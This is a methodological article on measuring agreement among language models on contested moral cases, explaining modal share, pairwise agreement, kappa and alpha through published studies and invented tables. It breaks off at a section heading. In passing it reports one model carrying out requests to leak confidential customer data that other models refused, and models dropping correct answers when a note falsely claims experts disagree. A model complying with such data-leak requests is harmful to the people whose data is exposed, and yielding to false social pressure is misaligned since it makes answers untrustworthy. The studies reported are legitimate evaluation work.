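# Measuring agreement among language models on contested moral judgements

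## Language models as raters of moral cases

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer written questions. People ask these models moral questions, such as whether a white lie is acceptable or who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. Research on their answers has grown quickly. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that test the moral competence of language models, 34 of them from 2024. All but one collect judgements on particular cases.

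Some studies give several models the same dilemmas and report how far their answers agree, often as a single number. That number depends on which statistic the researchers used, which dilemmas they included and how they asked for an answer. The effect of each choice is easier to understand alongside the underlying data.

The data form a table with a row for each case (one dilemma or scenario) and a column for each model. Each cell holds a verdict, the model's answer to that case. The models together make up the panel, and the statistics treat each model as one rater, much as a medical study might treat each of several doctors who read the same X-rays.

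In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. The models could choose from five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. In one post, the writer had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the writer, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison sided with the writer, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both siblings. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly for its spread of verdicts. On most posts, three to five of the seven models gave the same verdict.

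The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to tell it to output one of two words. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind, which tells the model to act as an impartial moral evaluator and to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" with a short rationale. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave the same 100 cases to each of five models from five developers and asked for a verdict in words, a binary judgement, a confidence rating, a label for the ethical framework behind the answer, some sentences of reasoning and the principle applied. The agreement figures use only the binary judgement. Madur put each case to each model three times with its reasoning mode off (or at its lowest setting) and three times with it on. Of the 3,000 calls, 37 failed or returned unusable text, and in reasoning mode one model had a result on only 99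 of the 100 cases.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, an older study by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), went further still in separating the verdict from the wording of the question. It surveyed 28 models on 1,367 cases, each with two possible actions. The researchers wrote every question in six forms (three templates, with the two actions in either order), sampled several answers to each form and averaged the results. Each model's score on a case is therefore the probability that it picks a given action, and anyone who wants a plain verdict has to choose a cut-off.

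### Who builds such tables, and why

Many researchers want to know how the verdicts of models from different developers differ. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, which gives models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a sales manager demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would break a duty-based principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused.

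Other panels of models are used as judges. Philosophy Bench, for example, uses three models, including Opus 4.7, to score responses by majority vote. Researchers use model judges because they are faster and cheaper than people, but the judges sometimes score the same response differently, so researchers need to measure how well they agree. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used Claude and GPT-4o to code moral content along nine dimensions, and their agreement fell below the threshold set in advance on all nine.

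A third group of researchers looks for disagreement because it may reveal that a case or a rule is unclear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had a panel of five models judge whether responses complied with written rules, and recorded for each rule the share of cases with at least one dissenter. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies the same idea to policies. Raters decide whether a policy permits or prohibits each of a set of realistic cases, and their average disagreement serves as a measure of the policy's ambiguity, relative to those cases and raters.

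The largest search of this type comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 user requests that force a trade-off between two values and collected responses from twelve models. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial divergence. They also checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's published behaviour specification. All five failed the check on 5.1 percent of the requests where they strongly disagreed, compared with 1.1 percent of randomly drawn requests. This is decent evidence that disagreement helps locate problems, but the failures still need to be read one by one because the check relied on three judge models, and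 any two of them agreed on only about 70 percent of responses.

Low agreement can be a problem for a study or the result it set out to find. It is a problem when a panel of judges gives a score, because the score then depends on who the judges are. But a study of how readers interpret a rule may be looking for disagreement, which can suggest that the rule needs rewriting.

### Four things called agreement

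In this literature, "agreement" can mean agreement between models, of one model with itself, between models and people, or in the reasons given. Sachdeva and van Nuenen report all four on the same posts, so readers can see how much the four differ. They measure agreement on verdicts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

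Agreement between models is measured by comparing the cells along a row. In this study, agreement between pairs of models ranged from −0.64 (Claude Haiku and Mistral) to 0.33 (Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison).

Measuring a model's agreement with itself, or self-consistency, requires asking it the same question more than once. Across repeated runs, self-consistency ranged from 0.37 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Claude Haiku.

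Measuring the models' agreement with people means adding a column of human verdicts to the table. Here that column held the verdict of the highest-scoring Reddit comment on each post. GPT-4 agreed most with these verdicts, at 0.34, and Mistral least, at −0.52.

Agreement in reasons is the similarity between the explanations that models give for their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the vocabulary of these explanations using a similarity score on which 1 means the same mix of words, and pairs of models scored between 0.25 and 0.40. Shared vocabulary is a rough measure of shared moral reasons, since two models can both mention harm but give it quite different weight.

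None of the four measures can substitute for another. Mistral was fairly self-consistent (0.71), but its agreement with every other model was negative; it blamed both sides or neither in about three quarters of the posts. Claude Haiku was the most self-consistent model, but its agreement with the Reddit verdicts was only 0.17. Verdicts and reasons can also change at different rates. When Madur switched on DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning mode, the model's verdict changed in 8 percent of cases and its label for its own ethical framework changed in 19 percent.

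The seven models in the Reddit study are old, so its figures should not be taken to describe current models. Madur's five models from 2026 reached an alpha of 0.78 with reasoning off. Madur also used different cases and allowed two possible verdicts instead of the Reddit study's five. Any of these differences could have affected alpha, so comparing the two studies does not establish that models have converged.

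The name of an agreement measure does not reliably show what a paper has compared. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports a "peer-agreement" score for 20 models, which is the fraction of a model's reasoning traces that other models accept as coherent, not the agreement between the models' verdicts. The same paper measures self-consistency by the average similarity of five sampled judgements, whereas *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the share of cases on which all three runs give the same verdict.

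### Why contested cases have no answer key

In many fields, it is reasonable to treat high agreement among raters as a good result, because someone can check their answers against a key. A biopsy, for example, shows which doctors read an X-ray correctly. Measuring the accuracy of moral verdicts would also require such a key, and most researchers proceed as if they had one. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed compare the models' judgements with a reference standard, usually the answers of crowd-workers or experts.

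In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) examines what such a standard measures. His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that gathered nearly 40 million data points on what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. If most players would spare the larger group, a benchmark built on the game counts that choice as correct. LaCroix argues that a program's score on such a benchmark measures only how closely it matches average opinion. Philosophers design dilemmas as thought experiments, and he thinks using them as test questions mistakes their purpose.

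*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) raises a more radical objection. An answer key presupposes that moral facts exist and that people can know them, and experts dispute both assumptions. The first part of this objection will not persuade readers who are confident that moral facts exist.

The argument in *Beyond Verdicts* holds whatever the answer to that question. Following John Rawls, Snoswell and colleagues begin by observing that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. To turn their judgements into an answer key, someone has to aggregate them, and different methods yield different keys. Majority voting can even produce a key that contradicts itself. Suppose two of three people think that a promise was made, and two of three think that such a promise would still bind, but only one person thinks both. The majority then accepts each premise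 but rejects the conclusion that there is a binding promise.

Annotators disagree in practice. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated the same 100 dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on 83 to 89 percent of dilemmas when classifying the status of the person described, but on only 65 to 68 percent for one set of decisions about which action was preferable. The researchers resolved the remaining disagreements by majority vote, which gives every item a label but does not make the minority's judgement any less reasonable.

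Some moral cases do have an answer that hardly anyone disputes, and scoring models against an answer key is harmless for those. Scherrer and colleagues separated 687 cases in which annotators judged one action clearly preferable ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") from 680 in which neither action was. If a panel of models agrees on driving on in a case like the pedestrian one, the panel is wrong. Even when a case has no single right answer, some verdicts can be unacceptable. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to test whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could defend, which only 10 of the 69 papers they examined attempt.

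Researchers define contested cases in two ways. Scherrer and colleagues sorted their cases by human judgement, before any of the 28 models had answered. Madur sorted by the models' verdicts and set aside the 21 cases on which at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest. The two methods can classify the same case differently, since people may be split over a dilemma on which every model gives the same verdict. A study therefore has to state whether it used human judgement or model verdicts to identify contested cases.

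Agreement among language models cannot count as accuracy on moral cases where people disagree. If five models all answer "permissible", we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they share a defensible view or a common bias. A 3–2 split does not necessarily mean that any model is wrong, because a thoughtful person might give either answer.

### Two small data sets

Real tables differ in several respects at once, as the Reddit study's and Madur's do, so it is hard to tell which difference affects a given statistic. Two invented tables make the comparison cleaner. Each gives five models' verdicts on ten cases, either permissible or impermissible, with no missing cells.

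| Case | Set A: models answering "permissible" | Set A: split | Set B: models answering "permissible" | Set B: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4–1 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3–2 | 5 | 5–0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3–2 | 4 | 4–1 |
| 8 | 1 | 4–1 | 4 | 4–1 |
| 9 | 0 | 5–0 | 3 | 3–2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5–0 | 3 | 3–2 |

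The counts do not record which model dissented on which case. Statistics that treat the five models as interchangeable do not need this information, but a comparison of two named models would need each model's individual ratings.

Both sets contain six unanimous cases, two 4–1 splits and two 3–2 splits, so they can't be told apart by how often or how evenly the panel divided. They differ only in which verdict has the majority. In Set A, "permissible" is the majority verdict in six cases and "impermissible" in four, and 30 of the 50 verdicts are "permissible". In Set B, "permissible" is the majority verdict in all ten cases and accounts for 44 of the 50 verdicts.

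## The share of models that give the most common verdict

The simplest summary of a case is its modal share, the fraction of the panel that gives the most common verdict. If four of five models answer "permissible" and one answers "impermissible", the modal share is 0.8. Researchers usually average this figure over all cases. Set A and Set B each have six cases with a modal share of 1, two with 0.8 and two with 0.6, so the mean for each set is 0.88.

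The measure still works when verdicts tie for most common. For the Reddit post about emergency contraception, three verdicts each came from two of the seven models, so the modal share is two sevenths, or 0.29.

Some studies count cases instead of averaging shares. The unanimity rate, the fraction of cases on which every model gives the same verdict, is 60 percent in both sets. A more lenient rule counts a case as agreed once the modal share reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of four models out of five, the panel agrees on 80 percent of the cases in each set. Counting cases loses some detail. For example, the unanimity rate treats a 4–1 split and a 3–2 split alike.

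The choice between an average and a count can change which model looks more consistent. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models chose actions in strategic games (not moral dilemmas), with each model answering every scenario five times. The five answers can be treated like the verdicts of five raters. GPT-5 had a slightly higher mean modal share than GPT-5-mini, 87.2 percent against 86.5. But GPT-5-mini gave five identical answers more often, in 66.9 percent of scenarios against 61.4. It also had more scenarios in which no action was chosen at least three times, which lowered its average.

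### Counting pairs of models

Pairwise agreement is the fraction of model pairs that give the same verdict. Five models form ten pairs. On a 4–1 split, the four models in the majority form six pairs that agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. On a 3–2 split, three pairs agree within the majority and one within the minority, so it is 0.4.

| Split | Modal share | Unanimous | At least 4 of 5 | Pairwise agreement |
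|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | no | yes | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | no | no | 0.4 |
| All ten cases, Set A or Set B | 0.88 | 60% | 80% | 0.80 |

A short formula gives the same result for a panel of any size. If n models give a particular verdict, they form n(n − 1)/2 agreeing pairs, and a panel of m models has m(m − 1)/2 pairs in all. Adding up the agreeing pairs for every verdict and dividing by the total gives:

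pairwise agreement = (m × S − 1) / (m − 1)

Here S is the sum of the squared verdict shares. For a 4–1 split, S is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the formula gives (5 × 0.68 − 1)/4 = 0.6. S is the probability that two models drawn at random from the panel give the same verdict, when the same model can be drawn twice. The rest of the formula removes the cases where a model is matched with itself, which make a noticeable difference in a small panel.

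When there are only two possible verdicts, modal share and pairwise agreement always rank single cases in the same order. Across several cases, though, two panels with the same mean modal share can differ in mean pairwise agreement. A panel that splits 5–0 on one case and 3–2 on another has a mean modal share of 0.8, as does a panel that splits 4–1 twice. Mean pairwise agreement is 0.7 for the first panel and 0.6 for the second, because pairwise agreement depends on the squares of the shares, which gives extra weight to lopsided votes.

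The formula also lets readers work out splits that a paper does not list. Madur reports that, with reasoning off, an average of 5.4 of the ten model pairs agreed on the 21 cases that divided the panel. Each of those cases must have had either six agreeing pairs (a 4–1 split) or four (a 3–2 split), so an average of 5.4 means that about 15 cases split 4–1, with one model against the other four, and about 6 split 3–2. This suggests that single outliers were behind many of the disagreements, although Madur takes the figure to mean that they were not.

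Adding the 79 unanimous cases brings that panel's mean pairwise agreement to about 0.90. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure, 0.912, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral items with two possible answers each. Three models choosing between two answers can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so this figure implies that they were unanimous on about 87 percent of the items.

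The unanimity rates of the two studies, 87 and 79 percent, differ more than the pairwise figures do. Nearly all of that gap comes from panel size, because each added model might disagree with the rest, which can lower the unanimity rate but never raise it. Three models picked at random from Madur's five would be unanimous on about 86 percent of the cases. Pairwise agreement has no built-in tendency to rise or fall as the panel grows.

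### What random verdicts would score

Suppose that three models each choose between two verdicts by tossing a fair coin. All three agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split 2–1, so the expected modal share is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75. A modal share of 0.75 among three models can therefore look like substantial agreement even when the answers are random.

| Models in the panel | Lowest possible modal share | Expected modal share | Expected unanimity rate | Expected pairwise agreement |
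|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 6% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.006% | 0.50 |

With two possible verdicts, the most common one always gets at least half the votes, so the modal share cannot fall below 0.50. If each model chose its verdict by a fair coin flip, the modal share in a small panel would usually be well above half. In larger panels the split would tend to be closer to even, and the expected modal share would fall towards 0.50. Expected pairwise agreement would be 0.50 whatever the panel's size, because any two coin flips match half the time.

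A mean modal share of 0.75 would therefore be unremarkable for three models but well above the random level for fifteen. The 0.88 in Sets A and B should be compared with 0.69, the random level for five models, not 0.50. The number of models also affects how often random verdicts meet a threshold. With an 80 percent threshold, random verdicts qualify on 37.5 percent of cases for five models (at least four agreeing) but only 3.5 percent for fifteen (at least twelve agreeing).

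Strict unanimity has the opposite problem in large panels, because a tiny amount of variation breaks it. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies such a rule to repeated answers from the same model, calling the model deterministic on a dilemma if its answers on all 100 runs matched. This happened for 52.4 percent of the combinations of model and dilemma. A model with a 99 percent chance of giving one particular answer on each run would meet that standard only 37 percent of the time with 100 runs, but 95 percent of the time with five.

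The agreement expected by chance falls as the number of answer options rises. If models pick at random among k equally likely verdicts, expected pairwise agreement is 1/k, or 0.20 for the five verdicts in the Reddit study. If seven models chose this way among five verdicts, an average of 2.9 would give the most common one. On most of the Reddit posts, three to five models gave the most common verdict, and the low end of that range is about what random answers would produce.

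Papers can print the match rate expected by chance next to the score. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measured two models' similarity by how often their answers matched, then told the models their score before they played a cooperation game. They reported that two random players would match on 49.4 percent of the two-option moral dilemmas compiled by Scherrer and colleagues, and on 24.9 percent of the questions in a personality questionnaire with four options per question. A score of 60 percent would therefore be fairly weak evidence of similarity on the dilemmas and much stronger evidence on the questionnaire.

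Agreement between people should also be compared with chance. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, two annotators agreed on 65 percent of decisions, only 15 points above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.30.

### Repeated answers in a healthcare study

A modal share can also describe one model's repeated answers. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied how models judge patients whose own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. In the main scenarios, two patients need the same donated kidney, and one has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The researchers tested twelve models, seven both with and without reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of a scenario in ten separate sessions, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs.

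Seven of the questions used rating scales, three with five points and four with seven. For each of these questions, Hosseini and colleagues calculated the share of a configuration's ten answers that gave its most common rating, averaged over the versions of the scenario. They call this the modal-response frequency. The median across configurations ranged from 63 to 84 percent, depending on the question, and was highest for whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour, asked on the five-point scale.

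The 84 percent measures self-consistency, since the ten "raters" are ten runs of the same model. It doesn't measure agreement across the panel, because each of the 19 configurations could give the same rating in all ten runs while the panel as a whole was spread across all five ratings.

The paper compares the medians with chance baselines of 20 percent for five options and 14 percent for seven, which is one divided by the number of options. These baselines are too low for the modal response, because it is identified after the ten answers are in, and some option almost always gets more than its even share by luck. They would be right for an option chosen in advance, such as "neutral".

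With ten answers and five options, the lowest possible share for the most common option is 20 percent, which requires every option to come up exactly twice. Random answers do this about 1 percent of the time. With seven options, the lowest possible share is also 20 percent, rather than 14 percent, because at least one option must come up twice. If the ten answers are random, the most common option has an average share of about 38 percent with five options and 32 percent with seven. These averages would approach 20 and 14 percent only with a very large number of answers.

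The study's conclusion still holds after the correction, because every median is well above the random level, though by a smaller margin. The lowest median, 63 percent on a seven-point question, is about twice what random answers would give, whereas it appears to be more than four times the published baseline.

### Using agreement to select cases

Researchers can also use threshold rules to remove cases on which models disagree. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models change their answers when a note claims that experts or most people favour one option. It used 2,000 two-option moral items from the ETHICS benchmark, balanced so that the benchmark's answer was option A for half of them and option B for the rest.

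The models often changed their answers to follow the notes, possibly because the items were ambiguous. To check this, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on items for which at least seven of the nine models had given the same answer before seeing any note. They included these items whether or not the shared answer matched the benchmark, because they also needed to study how models correct answers that do not match. Misleading notes with the strongest wording led models to abandon a benchmark-matching answer 37.1 percent of the time on all items and 34.3 percent of the time on this subset, so ambiguity of this kind does not seem to explain much of the effect.

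The check is less reliable the more ambiguous items pass the filter, which requires at least seven of the nine models to agree. If the models chose between two verdicts at random, 18 percent of items would pass (92 of the 512 possible outcomes). Counts in the paper imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral items passed, or 67 percent. If the models were effectively guessing on every item that failed, those 651 items would be 82 percent of all guessed items, and about 140 more guessed items would have passed. That is about a tenth of the agreed set, which is tolerable for a robustness check. The true number could be higher, because four of the nine models belong to the Llama family and related models may guess alike.

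On the 1,349 moral items that passed, the models' agreed answers matched the benchmark only 51 percent of the time. Kim and Flanigan applied the same rule to 1,000 factual questions. On the 635 that passed, the agreed answers were correct about 78 percent of the time.

The panel's frequent agreement is surprising because it matched the balanced labels no better than chance. One possible explanation is that the models share a leaning towards one of the options. Nine models that always picked option A would meet the seven-of-nine rule on every item and match exactly half of the labels, and a weaker leaning could produce a similar pattern. The items' format may also have contributed. Machidon and colleagues collected new human judgements on 500 items from the same benchmark, and their three models matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of them. Newer models and more careful selection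 of items could also account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

### What raw shares leave out

Readers need no statistical training to understand a raw share, such as "four of the five models said this was permissible", and they can check it against the table. Each case also has its own raw share, so a researcher can find and read the cases that divided the panel most. Chance-corrected coefficients are harder to use this way because they depend on how the verdicts divide across the whole table.

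But a raw share doesn't show which models dissented. With the same splits in Set A, one model could be in the minority on all four split cases. The other four models would then have a mean pairwise agreement of 0.90, and the panel's 0.80 would largely reflect that one model's dissent. Or one model could be in the majority on all four, and removing it would lower the figure to 0.77.

In the healthcare study, for example, Hosseini and colleagues asked who should receive the kidney, and the models chose to decide at random in 82.6 percent of trials. Llama 4 Scout, one of the 19 configurations, never chose this option and accounts for about 30 percent of the exceptions. The overall percentage doesn't show whether the exceptions come mostly from one model or are spread across all of them. Reporting agreement separately for each pair of models, as Madur does, makes this kind of outlier visible.

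Raw shares also do not show whether the models are responding to the cases. Five programs that always print "permissible" would have a modal share, a unanimity rate and a pairwise agreement of 1. Set B is closer to this situation than Set A, because always answering "permissible" would match 88 percent of the verdicts in Set B but only 60 percent in Set A. Every statistic in this section is the same for both sets, so telling them apart requires a coefficient that accounts for how often the panel gives each verdict overall.

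## Correcting for chance with kappa and alpha

According to *Beyond Kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, early studies of agreement between raters reported the raw proportion of matching answers. Some of those matches would occur by chance, as the coin-toss figures in the previous section show. Chance-corrected coefficients estimate how many matches to expect by chance and discount them.

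Suppose that chance alone would produce agreement of 0.50 and a panel reaches 0.80. The panel has gained 0.30 over chance. The most it could have gained is 0.50, because perfect agreement is 1, so it has made 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 of the possible gain. In general:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives the same scale as alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Some authors use the algebraically identical form 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

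Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all have this form. For plain verdicts with no missing cells, they differ only in how they calculate chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa for two models

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. Here are two invented models that have each judged 100 cases:

| | Model 2: permissible | Model 2: impermissible | Total |
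|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: permissible | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Model 1: impermissible | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The models agree on 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Cohen defined chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, but at their own usual rates. The University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)* gives the same definition. Model 1 answers "permissible" 65 percent of the time and Model 2 55 percent of the time. By chance, both would answer "permissible" on 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575 of cases and "impermissible" on 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.515.

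kappa = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.285 / 0.485 = 0.59

A kappa of 0.59 means that the models disagreed 59 percent less often than chance would predict, not that they agreed on 59 percent of cases. Random verdicts at these rates would produce 48.5 disagreements, and the models had 20.

Given their totals, these two models could not have reached a kappa of 1. Model 1 answers "permissible" ten more times than Model 2, so they must disagree on at least ten cases. If they agreed on the other 90, kappa would be 0.79.

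### Fleiss' kappa for a panel

Cohen's method covers only two raters. *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* lists several extensions to larger groups published over the following two decades, including one by Joseph Fleiss in 1971. His version is now commonly used for panels of language models. It requires the same number of verdicts on every case but does not account for which model gave each one.

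Observed agreement in Fleiss' kappa is the mean pairwise agreement from the previous section. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled all the verdicts and squared the overall share of each. In Set A, 30 of the 50 verdicts are "permissible", so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Mean pairwise agreement is 0.80, which gives:

Fleiss' kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58

Fleiss' kappa does not reduce to Cohen's kappa when there are two raters. For the two models with 100 cases, Fleiss' method uses the pooled share of "permissible", which is 60 percent, and puts chance agreement at 0.52 instead of 0.515. This gives a coefficient of 0.583, compared with 0.588 for Cohen's kappa.

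This difference is tiny because the two models answer "permissible" at similar rates, but it can be very large when the rates differ. Suppose one model answers "permissible" on 90 percent of cases and another on 10 percent, each choosing those cases at random. They match on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases. Cohen's chance agreement is also 0.18, because it uses each model's own rate, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa instead pools the verdicts, which split evenly, so its chance agreement is 0.50 and the coefficient is (0.18 − 0.50)/0.50 = −0.64.

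Both results are defensible. Cohen's kappa is 0 because the two models' verdicts do not vary together from case to case. Fleiss' kappa is strongly negative because it also counts a difference in overall leaning as disagreement. The difference in leaning matters to researchers who want to know whether one model could replace another as a judge, since replacing the first model with the second would reverse most of the verdicts.

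### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people code the same texts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With unordered verdicts and a complete table, observed disagreement is one minus the mean pairwise agreement, or 0.20 for Set A.

Expected disagreement also comes from the pooled verdicts, but Krippendorff in effect draws two of them without putting the first one back. Set A has 30 "permissible" and 20 "impermissible" verdicts. The probability that two such draws differ is 2 × 30 × 20 / (50 × 49) = 0.490, so:

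alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.490 = 0.59

Fleiss' method corresponds to putting the first verdict back, which makes a chance match slightly more likely. Alpha is therefore a little higher whenever agreement is imperfect. For a complete table of unordered verdicts, the exact relation is:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / number of verdicts

For Set A, this adds 0.42/50, or about 0.008. A study with thousands of verdicts will get nearly the same value from both coefficients, but the two can differ noticeably in a very small table. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, while Fleiss' kappa for the same answers would be 0.048.

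Alpha can also handle missing verdicts, which are common when a model refuses to answer or returns unusable text. Krippendorff compares each verdict with the others on the same case and weights the comparisons so that every verdict counts once. A case with three verdicts carries three quarters of the weight of a case with four. A case with only one verdict drops out, because there is nothing to compare that verdict with.

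Another of his examples has four observers, twelve items and five categories, with seven of the 48 cells empty. One item has only one answer, which leaves 40 usable answers. Observed agreement is 0.80, the same as in Set A and in the table for the two models, but alpha is much higher, at 0.74, because the answers are spread over five categories and chance agreement is only 0.22.

If a model refuses mainly on the hardest cases and those cells are left empty, its agreement with the panel will probably look higher than if it had answered every case, because its remaining verdicts come from easier ones. A study that uses alpha because it allows missing verdicts should report how many are missing and on which cases.

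### Graded verdicts and merged categories

So far, any two different verdicts have counted as a complete disagreement. This is too strict for a graded scale, where "slightly wrong" is closer to "very wrong" than to "admirable".

Cohen dealt with this in 1968 by introducing weighted kappa, in which researchers give each combination of answers a credit between 0 and 1. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, illustrate it with 200 hypothetical cases that two raters sort into three categories:

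| Share of cases | Rater A: category 1 | Rater A: category 2 | Rater A: category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: category 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rater B: category 2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Rater B: category 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The raters match on 70 percent of cases. Chance agreement is 0.475, so ordinary kappa is 0.43. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for some disagreements. In this example, a disagreement between categories 1 and 2 earns no credit, one between 1 and 3 earns 0.44, and one between 2 and 3 earns 0.67. Observed agreement rises to 0.787 and chance agreement to 0.567, because random answers also earn partial credit. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.51. Different weights would give a different value, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states its weights.

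Alpha uses distance functions in place of weights. The nominal distance treats all mismatches alike. The interval distance is the squared difference between two ratings, so ratings of 1 and 5 count as sixteen times as far apart as ratings of 1 and 2. The ordinal distance uses only the order of the categories and grows with the number of ratings that fall between the two. The ratio distance measures differences relative to a true zero, which few scales of wrongness have.

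In Krippendorff's example with five categories, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal, 0.849 with the interval and 0.797 with the ratio. All four calculations use the same answers. The graded distances give higher values because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring categories.

Researchers sometimes avoid weights by merging categories, for example by reducing a seven-point scale to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Merging can remove disagreements but can't create new ones, so it never lowers raw agreement, though its effect on kappa is harder to predict.

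The University of York's *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* gives an example in which merging categories raises kappa. The data are two sets of health ratings for 366 people, on a scale of poor, fair, good and excellent. Merging poor with fair and good with excellent raises kappa from 0.13 to 0.31, because raw agreement rises from 0.44 to 0.71 while chance agreement rises less, from 0.36 to 0.58.

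But merging categories can lower kappa, as the three-category table from Fleiss and colleagues shows. Merging categories 2 and 3 raises kappa from 0.43 to 0.60. Merging categories 1 and 2 instead raises raw agreement to 0.86, but it also raises chance agreement to 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.22. With three categories, the original kappa is a weighted average of the values from the three possible mergers, so unless all three are equal, at least one merger raises kappa and at least one lowers it. Researchers should therefore choose their categories before they see the results, or report the coefficient for each reasonable grouping.

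### The lowest value a panel can reach

If one model always answers "permissible" and another always answers "impermissible", Fleiss' kappa for the pair is −1, and alpha is very close to −1 if the table is large. With m models, Fleiss' kappa is never below −1/(m − 1), so it cannot get close to −1 for a larger panel.

The proof uses the formula for pairwise agreement from the previous section, (m × S − 1)/(m − 1), where S is the sum of the squared verdict shares on a case. Averaging over all cases gives observed agreement, with the mean of S in place of S. Fleiss' chance agreement, C, is the sum of the squared overall shares. Each overall share is the average of the shares on the individual cases, and the average of some squares is never less than the square of the average. The mean of S is therefore at least C, which gives:

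observed agreement ≥ (m × C − 1) / (m − 1)

Subtracting C from both sides leaves:

observed agreement − C ≥ −(1 − C) / (m − 1)

Dividing both sides by 1 − C gives the result:

Fleiss' kappa ≥ −1 / (m − 1)

A panel reaches this floor when it splits in the same proportions on every case. For example, if three of five models answer "permissible" and two answer "impermissible" on every case, observed agreement is 0.40, chance agreement is 0.52 and Fleiss' kappa is −0.12/0.48 = −1/4.

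| Models in the panel | Lowest possible Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 7 | −0.17 |
| 15 | −0.07 |

Alpha for a complete table has the same floor whether it uses the nominal, ordinal or interval distance, so readers can quickly check published figures against it. A value well below the floor for the whole panel must either describe a comparison of fewer models or contain a mistake.

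### The range of alphas in the Reddit study

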